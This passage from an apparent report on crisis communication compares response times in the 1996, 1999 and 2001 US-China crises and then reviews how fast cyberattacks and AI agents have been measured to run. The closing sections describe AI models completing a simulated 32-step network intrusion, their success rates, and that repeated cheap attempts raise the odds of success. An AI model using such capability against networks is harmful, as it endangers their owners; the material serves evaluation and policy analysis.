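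Perry asked for a halt and did not get it. Instead, the two governments exchanged limits on their actions, under which Beijing would not attack and the carriers would not enter the Strait. Both sides kept moving forces for another two weeks, so this was a weaker result than the pause a fast incident might require. It was enough because the moves were slow and neither side needed the other to stop at once.

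Taiwan's actions also affected the crisis. American officials met the secretary-general of Taiwan's National Security Council in New York to tell him that US support was dependable but that Taiwan should avoid provocative exercises. Taiwan had planned a live-fire exercise on Mazu, an island close to the mainland, and Wu attributes its decision to postpone to pressure from Washington. Persuading a third government to show restraint also took time, which a comparison of C with W for two capitals leaves out.

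Nobody can say exactly when the response window would have closed. It might have closed if the carriers had entered the Strait, or if China had landed on an offshore island or fired over Taiwan itself. China had closed an area of sea east of Taiwan that its missiles could reach only by crossing the island, and it apparently cancelled two tests there. Ross suggests that the earlier tests may have already served Beijing's purpose, or that the carriers may have made its leaders more cautious. The evidence does not distinguish between these explanations, so it is hard to tell how much the American show of force helped end the crisis.

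How long the 1996 crisis took to settle depends on what counts as its end. The exercises ended 17 days after the announced start of the tests, and Ross describes no agreement to end them. The danger had therefore passed within three weeks, but repairing relations took longer. Lake went to Beijing for that purpose in July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Top U.S. Envoy Tries to Repair Ties With China*. In November Clinton and Jiang Zemin, China's president, agreed to exchange state visits. In December Perry met China's defence minister in Washington, on a trip the two governments had put off in March, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-China Meeting Focuses on Getting Along* (1996) reported. China had wanted a public American commitment on Taiwan since Lee's visit, and in June 1998 Clinton said in Shanghai that the United States did not support independence for the island. By that measure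 the dispute took about three years to settle.

### The bombing in Belgrade, May 1999

On the night of 7 May 1999 an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than 20 other people. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency. The Chinese government knew almost at once that American bombs had hit its embassy. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000) puts the strike at 5:45 a.m. Beijing time on 8 May and reports that the government issued a protest the same morning.

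| Step | Beijing time | Washington time | Time since the bombing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs hit the embassy | 05:45, 8 May | 17:45, 7 May | – |
| China issues its first protest | Morning, 8 May | Evening, 7 May | Under 7 hours |
| Crowds gather at US missions; China summons the US ambassador | Afternoon, 8 May | Early hours, 8 May | 6 to 12 hours |
| Clinton has expressed regret in public | By 03:26, 9 May | By 15:26, 8 May | Under 22 hours |
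| Secretary of State Albright goes to the Chinese embassy | Morning, 9 May | Night, 8 May | Just over a day |
| Clinton says "I apologize" | 10 or 11 May | 10 May | About 3 days |
| Clinton and Jiang speak by telephone | Night, 14 May | Morning, 14 May | About 6½ days |

Clinton was in Texas when the bombs hit the embassy, and he spent most of the next day looking at tornado damage in Oklahoma. At 3:26 that afternoon he called the British prime minister, Tony Blair, from his aircraft. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1999), he told Blair that he had just made a public statement calling the damage and deaths at the embassy inadvertent and expressing deep regret. He also asked whether they should call anyone else "to buck them up", meaning the allies. In the released parts of the memorandum, neither man mentions calling Jiang.

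That weekend Clinton asked to speak to Jiang to explain the mistake and ask for help restraining the crowds that had trapped Ambassador James Sasser in the US embassy in Beijing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hotline Between China, U.S. Runs Cold in Crisis*. He got no answer. When the two announced the hotline in 1997, Clinton had said its purpose was to let them "confer at a moment's notice".

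The presidents finally spoke on 14 May, in the morning Washington time (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*) and at night in Beijing, which was twelve hours ahead (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference*, 2000). Clinton repeated his regrets and promised an investigation. Jiang replied that he had noticed the renewed apology, that NATO should bear all the responsibility, and that the United States should investigate thoroughly and publish the results.

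The exact hour of Clinton's first attempt is unknown, so contact time can only be placed between five and six days. This hardly affects the comparison with W, since *s* + C is about six and a half days either way.

### Two accounts of the silence

Stanley Roth, the senior State Department official for East Asia, gave the American account to a congressional subcommittee on 27 May. *The Effects on US-China Relations of the Accidental Bombing* (USC US-China Institute, 1999) reproduces his testimony. He said the United States had acted promptly and properly throughout, and complained of an "inexplicable delay" before Jiang would take the call. He also said that Chinese state media had held back reports of the American apologies for "several crucial days", and that China had failed for several days to protect American diplomats.

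The Chinese Foreign Ministry mentions no refused call in either of its accounts. It says the conversation took place at Clinton's request, after he had sent Jiang a letter and signed a book of condolence, and it stresses what the Americans had yet to do. On 10 May Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan demanded a public and official apology, a full investigation, prompt publication of the results and severe punishment of those responsible. China also suspended high-level military exchanges, arms control consultations and the human rights dialogue with the United States. Wu, too, blames a slow and insufficient American response for worsening the crisis, but he also faults Beijing for adopting a conspiracy theory about the bombing and for protecting American missions badly.

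The two governments disagreed partly about what counted as an apology. *No Concessions to China After the Mistaken Embassy Bombing*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, credits Clinton with apologising within a day. The Chinese ministry says that on 8 May he expressed regret while trying to justify the bombing of Yugoslavia. Clinton's own account supports the Chinese description, since he told Blair that he had coupled his regrets with a reminder of why the strikes were necessary. He was addressing allied publics and Beijing in the same statement, and what he said to keep the alliance steady weakened the message to China.

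The delay was a choice, whatever the reason for it, because Jiang was able to speak to the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, over the Moscow–Beijing hotline on Monday 10 May. A Russian envoy also postponed a trip to Belgrade and flew to Beijing for consultations instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More Than Bombing Roils the Waters of U.S.-Sino Relations*. Foreign leaders had failed to get through to Beijing before. During the border fighting of 1969, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rang Beijing and asked for Mao, but a Chinese operator called him a revisionist and refused to connect him. Premier Zhou Enlai later told Richard Nixon that the operator had acted without orders. In June 1989, President George H. W. Bush tried to telephone Deng Xiaoping after the killings around Tiananmen Square, and nobody answered.

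The dates do not fit very well with the possibility that Jiang was waiting for an apology. Tang demanded one on the afternoon of 10 May, and Clinton said "I apologize" within a day, but Jiang did not take the call until the night of 14 May, more than three days later. In between, a Chinese aircraft brought home the dead and wounded, and on 13 May Jiang addressed a rally to welcome the embassy staff. The order of events suggests that he wanted to be seen honouring the victims before he was seen talking to the American president, though he may also have believed that the attack was deliberate and wanted to know more before he spoke. Either explanation would match Freeman's later observation that Chinese officials avoid contact until the top leadership has settled on a response.

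### What the six days did

Waiting gave the Chinese leaders time to choose a limited response. They broke off military contacts and insisted on stopping talks on China's entry to the World Trade Organization, but they left most economic ties alone. Paul Blackburn, the US embassy's public affairs officer, recalled in HuffPost's *Dealing with a PR Disaster* (2016) that the Chinese authorities had wanted to protect trade and tourism from the start and urged American companies not to pull out people or investment. American tourists carried on as usual. Blackburn's account suggests that Beijing did not need six days to decide to protect the economy, though it may have needed them to agree on the rest of the response.

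Meanwhile, the protests put diplomats in danger. Blackburn watched the first demonstration in Beijing from a street corner and concluded that the authorities had organised it, because two busloads of students came from each of the major universities with similar banners and slogans. The Foreign Ministry calls the protests spontaneous. The students' anger could well have been genuine even if the authorities organised the demonstration. During the afternoon the marchers began to throw stones, bottles and eventually petrol bombs. The embassy shut down completely for three days, and staff destroyed classified papers in case the crowd got in. Several people climbed the compound wall, and Marines in full battle gear persuaded them to climb back.

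The violence was worse in Chengdu, where demonstrators set fire to the US consul general's residence, broke through the consulate's outer door and were using a bicycle rack as a battering ram on the inner one when city security forces finally arrived. No American in China reported physical harm, but this was not because of planning in Washington or Beijing. If the police had come later, Clinton might have had to respond to a crowd killing Americans while Jiang was still not taking his calls.

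A faster phone call could not have kept the crowds from forming. They gathered on the afternoon of 8 May in China, the early hours of the morning in Washington, well before Clinton's public statement. A faster call might have shortened the protests if Jiang had agreed to send more police, but he did not need it to know what the Americans were saying. By the end of the second day, Clinton had publicly expressed regret and sent his letter, and Albright had visited the Chinese embassy in Washington. The state media had not yet told the Chinese public about the apologies, which probably did more than the unanswered hotline to keep people angry.

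A government can therefore get a message through quickly even when the other side refuses to talk. Washington got its explanation to Beijing in about a day, through an embassy and a letter. But it had no reply for nearly a week, and it needed one to know whether China believed the explanation and would protect American diplomats. After an AI accident, too, a government could send its explanation within hours and still not know whether it had changed anything.

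The protests subsided without a bargain between the presidents. Tom Fox, a US Army officer who taught at West Point, writes in War on the Rocks' *Bombs over Belgrade* (2019) that they did so within a week of the bombing. The US embassy's three-day closure ended around 11 May, three days before the presidents' call. The Chinese authorities had allowed the protests and seem to have decided on their own to rein them in.

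The six-and-a-half-day wait did no military harm because there was no military deadline. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, scholars in both countries agree that China has consistently sought to avoid military confrontation with the United States, even when it threatened or used force. But if either side had planned a further step within two days of the bombing, as Southland's army did within six hours in the border example, the two presidents would have spoken at least four and a half days too late. Contact this slow is safe only when W is at least a week.

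### Explaining a mistake

The promise that came out of the call in May took much longer to keep. On 16 June Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering presented the results of the American investigation in Beijing. In a statement reprinted in the Nautilus Institute's *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (2015), he said he had come "in fulfillment" of what Clinton had told Jiang by telephone and letter. He described three failures. An intelligence officer had located the target by comparing street numbers on parallel streets, a method suitable only for finding a general area. Military databases still had the Chinese embassy at its old address. Reviews at every level failed to catch the error.

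The Chinese government said the American explanation was not convincing. It could not believe that the United States did not know where the embassy was, or that so many checks had failed at once. American officials had had five weeks to work out a detailed and apparently honest account, but the details made it sound less likely. On 30 July the two governments agreed that the United States would pay $4.5 million for the dead and injured, and on 16 December, 222 days after the bombing, they agreed on $28 million for the damage to the embassy. China paid about $3 million for the damage to American buildings.

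The two governments settled the crisis without ever agreeing on why the bombing had happened. In November 1999 the British newspaper *The Observer* claimed that the United States had bombed the embassy on purpose because it was relaying messages for Serbian forces. Both governments denied this, but Fox writes that many people in China still regard the strike as deliberate.

Blackburn thought Washington had made the disbelief worse. He recalled that American officials showed the Chinese leadership charts and maps but never released them to the American public. The fullest public explanation came from a leak to the *New York Times*. When Joseph Prueher arrived as the new ambassador, he and his staff had to refer Chinese officials to a newspaper article because they had no official document to give them. A government would probably be just as reluctant to explain a software fault, since the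 explanation could expose how its cyber or weapons systems work, and the other side would have even less reason than China had in 1999 to believe it was a mistake.

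## The 2001 aircraft collision, and the three crises compared

Joseph Prueher, the ambassador who had arrived in Beijing with no official account of the Belgrade bombing to offer, was still there when an American and a Chinese aircraft collided in April 2001. He was better placed to discuss this accident because he was a retired admiral who had flown from aircraft carriers and had met Jiang Zemin several times while commanding American forces in the Pacific. Even so, he waited about ten hours on the first day before any Chinese official would see him.

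### The first two days

The collision happened at 9:07 a.m. Beijing time on Sunday 1 April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001). The Chinese fighter crashed into the sea, and searchers never found its pilot, Wang Wei. The American EP-3 fell thousands of feet before its commander, Shane Osborn, regained control. Twenty-six minutes after the collision, he landed it at Lingshui, the Hainan air base from which Wang had taken off. The Research Service thought Wang had probably misjudged a close pass while trying to impress or intimidate the Americans. China has always maintained that the EP-3 turned into Wang's plane.

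The most dangerous moment may have come during those 26 minutes. Osborn told The Wire China (2026) that the second Chinese fighter moved in behind his crippled plane and that its pilot asked for permission to shoot it down, which his superiors refused. Osborn doesn't explain how he learned this, and Tang Jiaxuan, China's foreign minister at the time, does not mention it in *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States* (2009). If this happened, the pilot's superiors had a few minutes at most to decide, before leaders in either capital knew there was a crisis, and they could refuse only because he needed their permission to fire.

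The table gives the order of events until an American official saw the crew.

| Beijing time | Hours since the collision | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 09:07, 1 April | 0 | The planes collide |
| 09:33 | ½ | The EP-3 lands, after its crew has radioed US Pacific Command |
| Morning | 1 to 3 | Prueher tries to reach the Foreign Ministry and gets no answer |
| 15:00 | 6 | US Pacific Command publishes a short account on its website |
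| 19:00 or 21:00 | 10 or 12 | Zhou Wenzhong, an assistant foreign minister, receives Prueher |
| About 22:00 | 13 | China announces the collision |
| Evening, 2 April | About 35 | Zhou and Prueher meet again |
| Late evening, 2 April | About 38 | President George W. Bush makes his first statement in Washington |
| Around midnight, 3 April | 63 | Brigadier General Neal Sealock, the US defence attaché, sees the crew |

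Washington learned of the collision within about an hour because the crew sent a message before landing. Beijing probably took longer to understand what had happened, although the plane was on a Chinese runway. According to Admiral Dennis Blair, who then commanded American forces in the Pacific, officials in Beijing received five different reports from Hainan, including ones from the navy, the army, the provincial governor and the Communist Party, and needed a while to work out what was true. Blair told The Wire China that he learned this at a seminar in Beijing some years later.

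Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld asked Blair whether China had staged the collision. Blair said no, because he had seen none of the other intelligence signs that would accompany an intentional incident. The White House asked the CIA whether Beijing was testing a president who had been in office for ten weeks. The CIA's analysts also said no. They thought the collision was the result of one pilot's behaviour, and his earlier risky passes were already in their databases.

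American officials explain the ministry's silence in several ways, which could all be true. Darryl Johnson, who handled the crisis at the State Department, told ADST, an oral history project on American diplomacy, that the ministry had no round-the-clock operations centre and that most senior leaders, including Jiang, had apparently gone out of town to plant trees for Arbor Day. Prueher thought Chinese officials wanted a plan before they spoke to anyone. Blair later heard from Chinese participants that they hadn't known what to do. Prueher remembers the first meeting starting at nine in the evening and Johnson remembers seven, so it came roughly nine to eleven hours after the first call.

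At that meeting, Zhou said that the American plane had rammed the Chinese one, invaded Chinese airspace and landed without permission, and he demanded an apology and reparations. Prueher rejected every point. The two men then spent most of two days arguing about whose fault the collision was, which Prueher later called a waste.

By then the Americans had gone public. Johnson says that the State Department put out a statement because Beijing had not replied, and that the Chinese resented this and thought the matter should be handled at a much higher level. Tang complained that the account on the Pacific Command's website, which appeared hours before the first meeting, did not mention the missing pilot. Bush's first statement did offer help with the search, but his second, on 3 April, was blunter and said it was time for China to send the crew home and return the plane. Secretary of State Colin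 Powell suggested that day that the United States formally express regret, but without success, according to Digital Journal's *White House Called Friends Of Bush Sr. For Advice*, which relayed a report in *Newsweek*. The Los Angeles Times' *Talks Nearly Out of Control in Early Hours* reports that American officials later said the first 48 hours had almost got out of control and that talking only about their own crew may have been a mistake.

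The Foreign Ministry promised access to the crew on the second day, but the officers holding them on Hainan refused it until late on the third. Ted Gong, a consular officer who went to the island, told The Wire China that his Chinese counterparts said they had no telephone line to Beijing, while he could speak to senior people in Washington almost at once. So a government can make a promise before it has control of its own forces. A government that promises to halt a runaway cyber operation might have the same trouble.

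### Six drafts of a letter

On 4 April Jiang left for a six-nation tour of Latin America. Before he went, Tang says, he put Hu Jintao, then vice president, in charge of the incident and made Tang personally responsible for the diplomacy. Dennis Wilder, who led the CIA's analysis of China, took Jiang's departure as a sign that he didn't want a crisis. But Johnson remembers that it brought the process almost to a stop, partly because Qian Qichen, the vice premier whom Powell knew best, was travelling with Jiang and would not take Powell's call.

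The dates in Tang's memoir fit Wilder's view better. The Americans delivered their first draft of a letter on the evening after Jiang left, and five more followed within three days.

| Draft | Delivered | What it contained, according to Tang | China's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evening, 5 April | Only "concern" about the missing pilot | Rejected it |
| 2 | Morning, 6 April | Regret to Wang's family, friends and comrades, with a refusal to apologise for the accident | Sent it back |
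| 3 | Evening, 6 April | Improved wording, which the Americans called final and said Bush had approved | Asked for more changes the next morning |
| 4 | Noon, 7 April | An apology to the Chinese people, but also a demand to remove the plane by 7 May | Sent it back |
| 5 | Evening, 8 April | "Very sorry", an admission that the plane had entered Chinese territory without permission, and no deadline for its return | Found that it basically met the demands |
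| 6 | Later that evening | Small changes of wording | Accepted it |

American officials told the Los Angeles Times that the necessary language was in place by Friday 6 April and that only minor "fiddling" followed. Both sides' accounts are self-serving. Washington wanted to appear to have held firm, while Tang claims that China forced the Americans to yield. Tang's version is more detailed and dates each draft, but nobody else confirms what the drafts contained.

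Even when both sides worked quickly, one round of drafting took several hours to half a day. The fastest was on 7 April, when the Chinese gave their comments in the morning and had a new draft by noon. Prueher said in a Georgetown University interview that Powell answered his questions within about an hour at any time of day or night, and he thought this speed had impressed the Chinese. If the next step had been six hours away, the two governments might have managed only one of the six exchanges of drafts they needed.

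Two changes in the American approach helped. Kenneth Lieberthal, a China scholar who had worked in the Clinton White House, happened to be in Beijing. He told Prueher that the Chinese would never admit fault and that he should stop arguing about it. Powell reluctantly agreed, and the Americans began calling the event simply a collision. Then on 6 April, in Chile, Jiang remarked that people in many countries say "excuse me" when they bump into each other in the street. CIA analysts told Bush that this meant Jiang would accept something less than a formal apology. The words "very sorry" reached Beijing two days later.

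Prueher was also sending messages through contacts outside the Foreign Ministry, because he suspected that the ministry wasn't telling the leaders what he wanted. Soon after becoming ambassador he had called on Jiang's close aide Zeng Qinghong, who told him they should not be seen together and gave him the name of Dai Bingguo, a senior Communist Party official. He also used Liu Mingkang, the president of the Bank of China. Prueher had drunk tea with both men long before the crisis. When he thanked Dai afterwards, Dai asked what for. In Georgetown University's interview Prueher called these contacts the "capillaries" of the system and admitted that he didn't know whether they had worked.

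At one crucial stage Blair offered to send an aircraft carrier. According to Elleman (2019), in *The EP-3 Standoff and Diplomatic Resolution (2001)*, Prueher would normally have favoured this, as he had in the Taiwan crisis, but he declined because too strong a signal might backfire and prolong the standoff. By Tang's account, three American warships were already near Hainan. A carrier would have given China's leaders something else to respond to while they were still trying to agree on a letter.

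Beijing also kept the dispute from spreading. Wilder noticed that Chinese censors were removing posts that called for attacks on the American embassy, which they had not done in 1999. Tang says some Chinese citizens wanted the government to put the crew on trial, but it did not.

### The last three days

The text was ready by the evening of 8 April by Tang's account, and earlier by the American one, but Prueher did not hand it over until 5:30 p.m. on 11 April. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., China Reach Standstill in Talks Over Plane Crew* reported that no talks took place in either capital on 10 April. An American official guessed that the proposal was working its way through the Chinese system, but Washington had no way to tell how far it had got. Chinese television news that evening seemed to be preparing viewers for the announcement that Wang was dead. The official news agency quoted Powell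 as saying he was sorry but left out his next sentence, that this was not an apology accepting responsibility.

President Jiang's absence didn't prevent an agreement. He was in Uruguay on 10 April, and Suarez, reporting for PBS on the 11th, said he was still touring South America when China announced the crew's release. Johnson must therefore be mistaken in remembering that the deadlock broke when Jiang came home on 9 or 10 April. Either Hu had the authority to settle the matter or Jiang approved it from abroad.

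In the short final text, *Amb. Prueher to Foreign Minister Tang (EP-3 Incident), 2001*, Prueher asks Tang to tell the Chinese people and Wang's family that "we are very sorry for their loss". He then says the Americans are "very sorry" that the plane entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance. He does not apologise for the collision or accept blame. He writes that the full picture is "still unclear" and proposes a meeting on 18 April to discuss the causes, the plane's return and ways to avoid another collision.

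The letter could therefore end the detention before the two governments agreed on what had happened. The existence of two Chinese translations also helped, because each government could tell its own public what it needed to. Elleman writes that the Chinese officials' version used *feichang bao qian*, which can imply responsibility, while the American embassy's used only *wan xi*, a weaker expression of regret. Prueher had signed the letter, so neither Bush nor Powell had personally written the words that Beijing was calling an apology.

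The agreement nearly failed that night. Richard Armitage, Powell's deputy, called Prueher at about ten to say that Rumsfeld would not let the charter plane leave Guam, because the Chinese had put nothing in writing and might embarrass the president. Prueher persuaded Rumsfeld by telephone, and the 24 crew members flew out on the morning of 12 April.

Recovering the aircraft took much longer. On 7 May the United States resumed reconnaissance flights near China, and Beijing then refused to let US technicians repair the EP-3 and fly it home. Prueher blames Rumsfeld's negotiators, who took over once the crew was out. He says the Chinese had privately agreed to let the plane fly out at the end of May. Tang says China refused because of the new flights and because flying the plane home would look as if nothing had happened. A chartered Russian cargo plane took the last pieces away on 3 July. China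 asked for about $1 million in costs, Washington offered $34,567, and China rejected the offer.

### The three crises side by side

Governments can also make contact below the level of presidents, so the table lists the first meeting between officials separately from the first conversation between presidents.

| | 1996: missile tests off Taiwan | 1999: embassy bombing in Belgrade | 2001: aircraft collision |
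|---|---|---|---|
| Event time | About 17 days, from the first launches to the end of the exercises | Seconds or minutes | Seconds, or 26 minutes if the event ended when the EP-3 landed |
| Recognition time | Close to zero, since China had announced the tests | Hours at most for who did it; the two sides never agreed why | About an hour in Washington, perhaps days in Beijing; the two sides never agreed on the cause |
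| First meeting between officials | Under 12 hours after the first launches | 6 to 12 hours after the bombing | 10 or 12 hours after the collision |
| First conversation between presidents | None known during the exercises | About 6½ days after the bombing | None before the crew's release |
| Settlement time | 17 days until the exercises ended, about three years for the wider dispute | 222 days until the last agreement on compensation | 10 days until the agreement on the crew, 11 until the crew left, 93 until the plane left, no agreement on costs |

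Some of these figures are uncertain. Nobody has published the exact hour of the first launches in 1996. The contact rows give the time from the start of the event, because the time of the first attempt to make contact is uncertain in each case. The figure for Beijing's recognition time in 2001 is based on Blair's memory of a seminar. For 2001, any settlement time of ten days or more is defensible, as is the view that the crisis was never settled.

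In 1999 and 2001, the violence was over before anyone could have made a phone call. The 2001 collision was probably shorter than most cyberattacks will be, but leaders still shaped what followed. They had time because neither side had planned a further step that would have cut the talks short.

In two of the crises, people were still at risk after the original act had ended. Demonstrators attacked American missions in China for up to three days after the Belgrade bombing, and China held the EP-3's crew for eleven days. But Beijing could restrain the crowds and release the crew whenever it chose, without first having to find out how.

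The military activity itself lasted for weeks only in 1996, and China had published its schedule, so officials did not have to stop a surprise attack. None of the three crises combined surprise with continuing harm. If an AI system broke into a foreign network for three hours and then stopped, the two governments would face a situation similar to that of 2001. If the system were still spreading when the first official answered the telephone, the three crises would offer little guidance.

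Chinese officials met American ones within about half a day in all three crises, even in 1999, when Jiang refused Clinton's call for most of a week. In 1996 the first meeting began an exchange of limits, but in 1999 and 2001 Chinese officials used it to protest, and the Americans then waited for a substantive reply. In 2001 the first concession, Sealock's visit to the crew, took 63 hours. A government that needs the other side to order a halt within six hours would need a useful answer in that time, and that answer can take much longer than the first meeting.

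The presidents did not have to speak to each other in 2001, although they approved what others negotiated. Prueher argues that presidents should not negotiate, because they have nobody above them to blame and cannot retreat without losing face. On this view, a hotline between presidents matters less in a fast incident than a trusted official on each side who can get an answer from the top within the hour. Prueher had such an official in Washington but was never sure he had one in Beijing.

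### Did the delay help?

People who took part in the 2001 crisis often credit the passage of time with settling it. Beijing could compare its five reports, and Prueher had a chance to drop the argument about fault. Wilder thought Jiang had to honour the lost pilot publicly before he could make a deal, and Wilder's analysts expected the mourning to last about a week. Tang, citing media reports, says the share of Americans who favoured an apology rose from under 20 percent to over 50 percent after China's ambassador appeared on CNN and compared the EP-3 to strangers loitering outside a family's house. He doesn't name the polls, and he had an interest in believing them.

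Delay also did damage, and in the first two days it did more harm than good. While the ministry was silent, the Americans made their case in public and positions hardened. In *Flare-Up with China*, the China scholar Gill (2001) thought that the two governments were well entrenched by 3 April. In the United States, the crew's relatives grew more upset, and some members of the public threatened Chinese diplomats by telephone. Johnson told a Chinese diplomat that a settlement within a week could look like a success, but that every day beyond that would hurt. On about the fifth day, the White House asked Wilder whether he was sure his advice to wait would work. He recalls that the word "hostage" was at the back of people's minds.

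Bush might have run out of patience if the mourning had lasted a month, and Wilder could not promise that it would be shorter. The dispute over the plane also got worse with time, since the flights resumed and the negotiators changed after the crew had left.

The delay seems to have helped when the two sides were talking and had something to work on, as from 5 to 8 April. Silence from one side made things worse, as it had in 1995, when Beijing misread Washington's restraint. Mourning the pilot, choosing words and preparing the public could all have come after the two governments had agreed not to escalate. But a government may not dare to make that agreement until it has sorted out conflicting reports.

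The delay may have made little difference. Prueher thought Beijing was restrained because it was close to joining the World Trade Organization, hoped to host the 2008 Olympics and had the United States as its largest trading partner. If those were the real reasons, China might have released the crew after three days or twenty. Most of the people who praise patience either advised it or conducted the talks.

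### How far three cases can go

All three crises ended without fighting, so there is no failure to compare them with, and anything they had in common looks like a cause of success. For example, Jiang was China's president in all three, and a much weaker Chinese military faced the United States each time. The people who were there disagree about whether a collision today would end the same way. Wilder thinks it would go much worse because the two governments trust each other less, and Prueher expects it to be harder. Blair thinks neither side would gain by escalating, and Jeremy Crandall, the lowest-ranking member of the EP-3's crew, is certain it would end as it did in 2001.

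Washington's recognition time was short in 2001 partly because the 24 crew members survived as witnesses. Osborn believes that if they had died, Americans might have concluded that China shot them down, and he says a very senior intelligence official told him it could have turned out much worse. The plane came within seconds of crashing into the sea, and the evidence for a quick and correct answer would have been lost with it. In a cyber incident the equivalent evidence might be logs, which an intruder can delete and the other government has no reason to trust.

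None of the cases shows what happens when forces on the spot already have permission to shoot back. The EP-3 was unarmed and had no escort, so it could not have returned fire even if the second Chinese fighter had attacked. Blair says that when the reconnaissance flights resumed, the Americans planned to keep fighters close by, and that Chinese pilots immediately behaved with more discipline. Escorts may well have made another collision less likely, but if one had happened, armed pilots would have been within range of each other, with only minutes or seconds to decide whether it was an accident.

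## How fast cyberattacks and autonomous weapons have been measured to run

Many of the speeds quoted for machines in combat were never measured. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture. Release 2.0* (2018), a design for software that would defend military devices, includes a timeline in which a program fails to reach its command post, asks two similar programs for help, gets no answer and cuts off the intruder by itself within 12 seconds. According to a note above the timeline, the durations are "in no way representative of execution speeds of any actual hardware or software".

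The security company Palo Alto Networks expects that AI-powered attacks may soon unfold in minutes, according to CyberScoop. The closest thing to a measurement is a simulation by the company's research team, Unit 42. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that AI agents in the simulation carried out a whole ransomware attack in about 25 minutes. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the company sells protection against such attacks and a simulation can leave out obstacles that would slow a real intruder.

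### AI systems in simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI models. Its best-known cyber test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from looking around to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

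In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the simulated attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 (AISI, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). A month later a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 (AISI, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). By July GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing the whole simulation (The Decoder).

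These results show that a model can do 20 hours of work without help, but not how long the model takes to do it. AISI limits each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and its posts on these results don't give running times in hours. The number of tokens can't be converted into hours without knowing how fast the model runs and how long it waits for the network to respond.

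AISI's "time horizons", which it bases on separate, shorter tasks, measure task length by the time a human expert would need, so they don't show how fast models work either. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete 80 percent of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. It estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model might finish a task of that length in one minute or in thirty.

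The simulated network is also an easy target because the model starts with access to it, nobody is defending it, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Repeated attempts might make up for some unreliability, and they needn't cost much. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, five at once have a 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent, chance of at least one success. AISI puts the cost of a full run at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker model that anyone can download. But each failed attempt might warn a network's defenders.

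### How fast real intruders move

Figures for real networks come mostly from companies that sell security services. CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first access and their move to a second machine. Among criminal groups it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. The company describes the average as a 65 percent increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. These numbers are widely cited, and the academic paper *BlueSTAR* (2026) uses both the average and the fastest time to argue that defenders need more automation.

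CrowdStrike's figures are probably measurements, but only of intrusions that it saw and in which the intruder reached a second machine. CrowdStrike links the increase in speed to AI, while its Google-owned competitor Mandiant is more cautious. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and that the vast majority still came from human and organisational failures.

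Some criminals break into networks and pass the access to other groups, who then steal data or demand a ransom. Mandiant found that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. According to Kutscher, this is because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the original break-in. Since the criminals had made their arrangements beforehand, the 22-second figure is weak evidence of how fast anyone works. Hand-offs occurred in only 9 percent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

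Spies are in less of a hurry than criminals and more likely to cause trouble between governments. The median espionage intrusion that Mandiant investigated in 2025 went undetected for 122 days, against 14 days for all intrusions. Some intruders stayed for nearly 400 days in network devices that keep few records, and many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. Recognition can therefore take months even if the intruder needed only half an hour to move through the network, and by then the evidence of how they got in may be gone.

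Cyberattacks can spread quickly without AI. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a 376-byte program that copied itself between machines, infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable computers on the internet within 10 minutes. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructed its spread from traffic that reached unused internet addresses and other monitored networks. Many sites blocked the worm's traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected nearly every vulnerable machine.

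Slammer's event time was hours at most, and its recognition time was far longer. Moore and colleagues thought that if the worm had spread for only ten minutes and then stopped, people would have needed hours or days to identify the attack. When they published their study that summer, nobody had found out who wrote the worm. Slammer chose its targets at random, and about 43 percent of the infected machines they recorded were in the United States and 6 percent in China. It carried no destructive code, but it flooded networks with traffic, which cancelled flights and disabled cash machines. A government that released it would have hit both its own side and its rival, without knowing what would break. This is an extreme form of the trade-off between speed and control that Maschmeyer described.

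### What AI shortens

AI helps with finding and exploiting flaws. Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in August that when someone had published a working demonstration of a flaw, 88 percent of the exploitation it observed came within 48 hours. Two groups that it links to China attacked within 24 hours. AI probably contributed to this speed, although a published demonstration also greatly helps human attackers. AI also shortens the work of moving from machine to machine, which makes up most of AISI's simulated attack.

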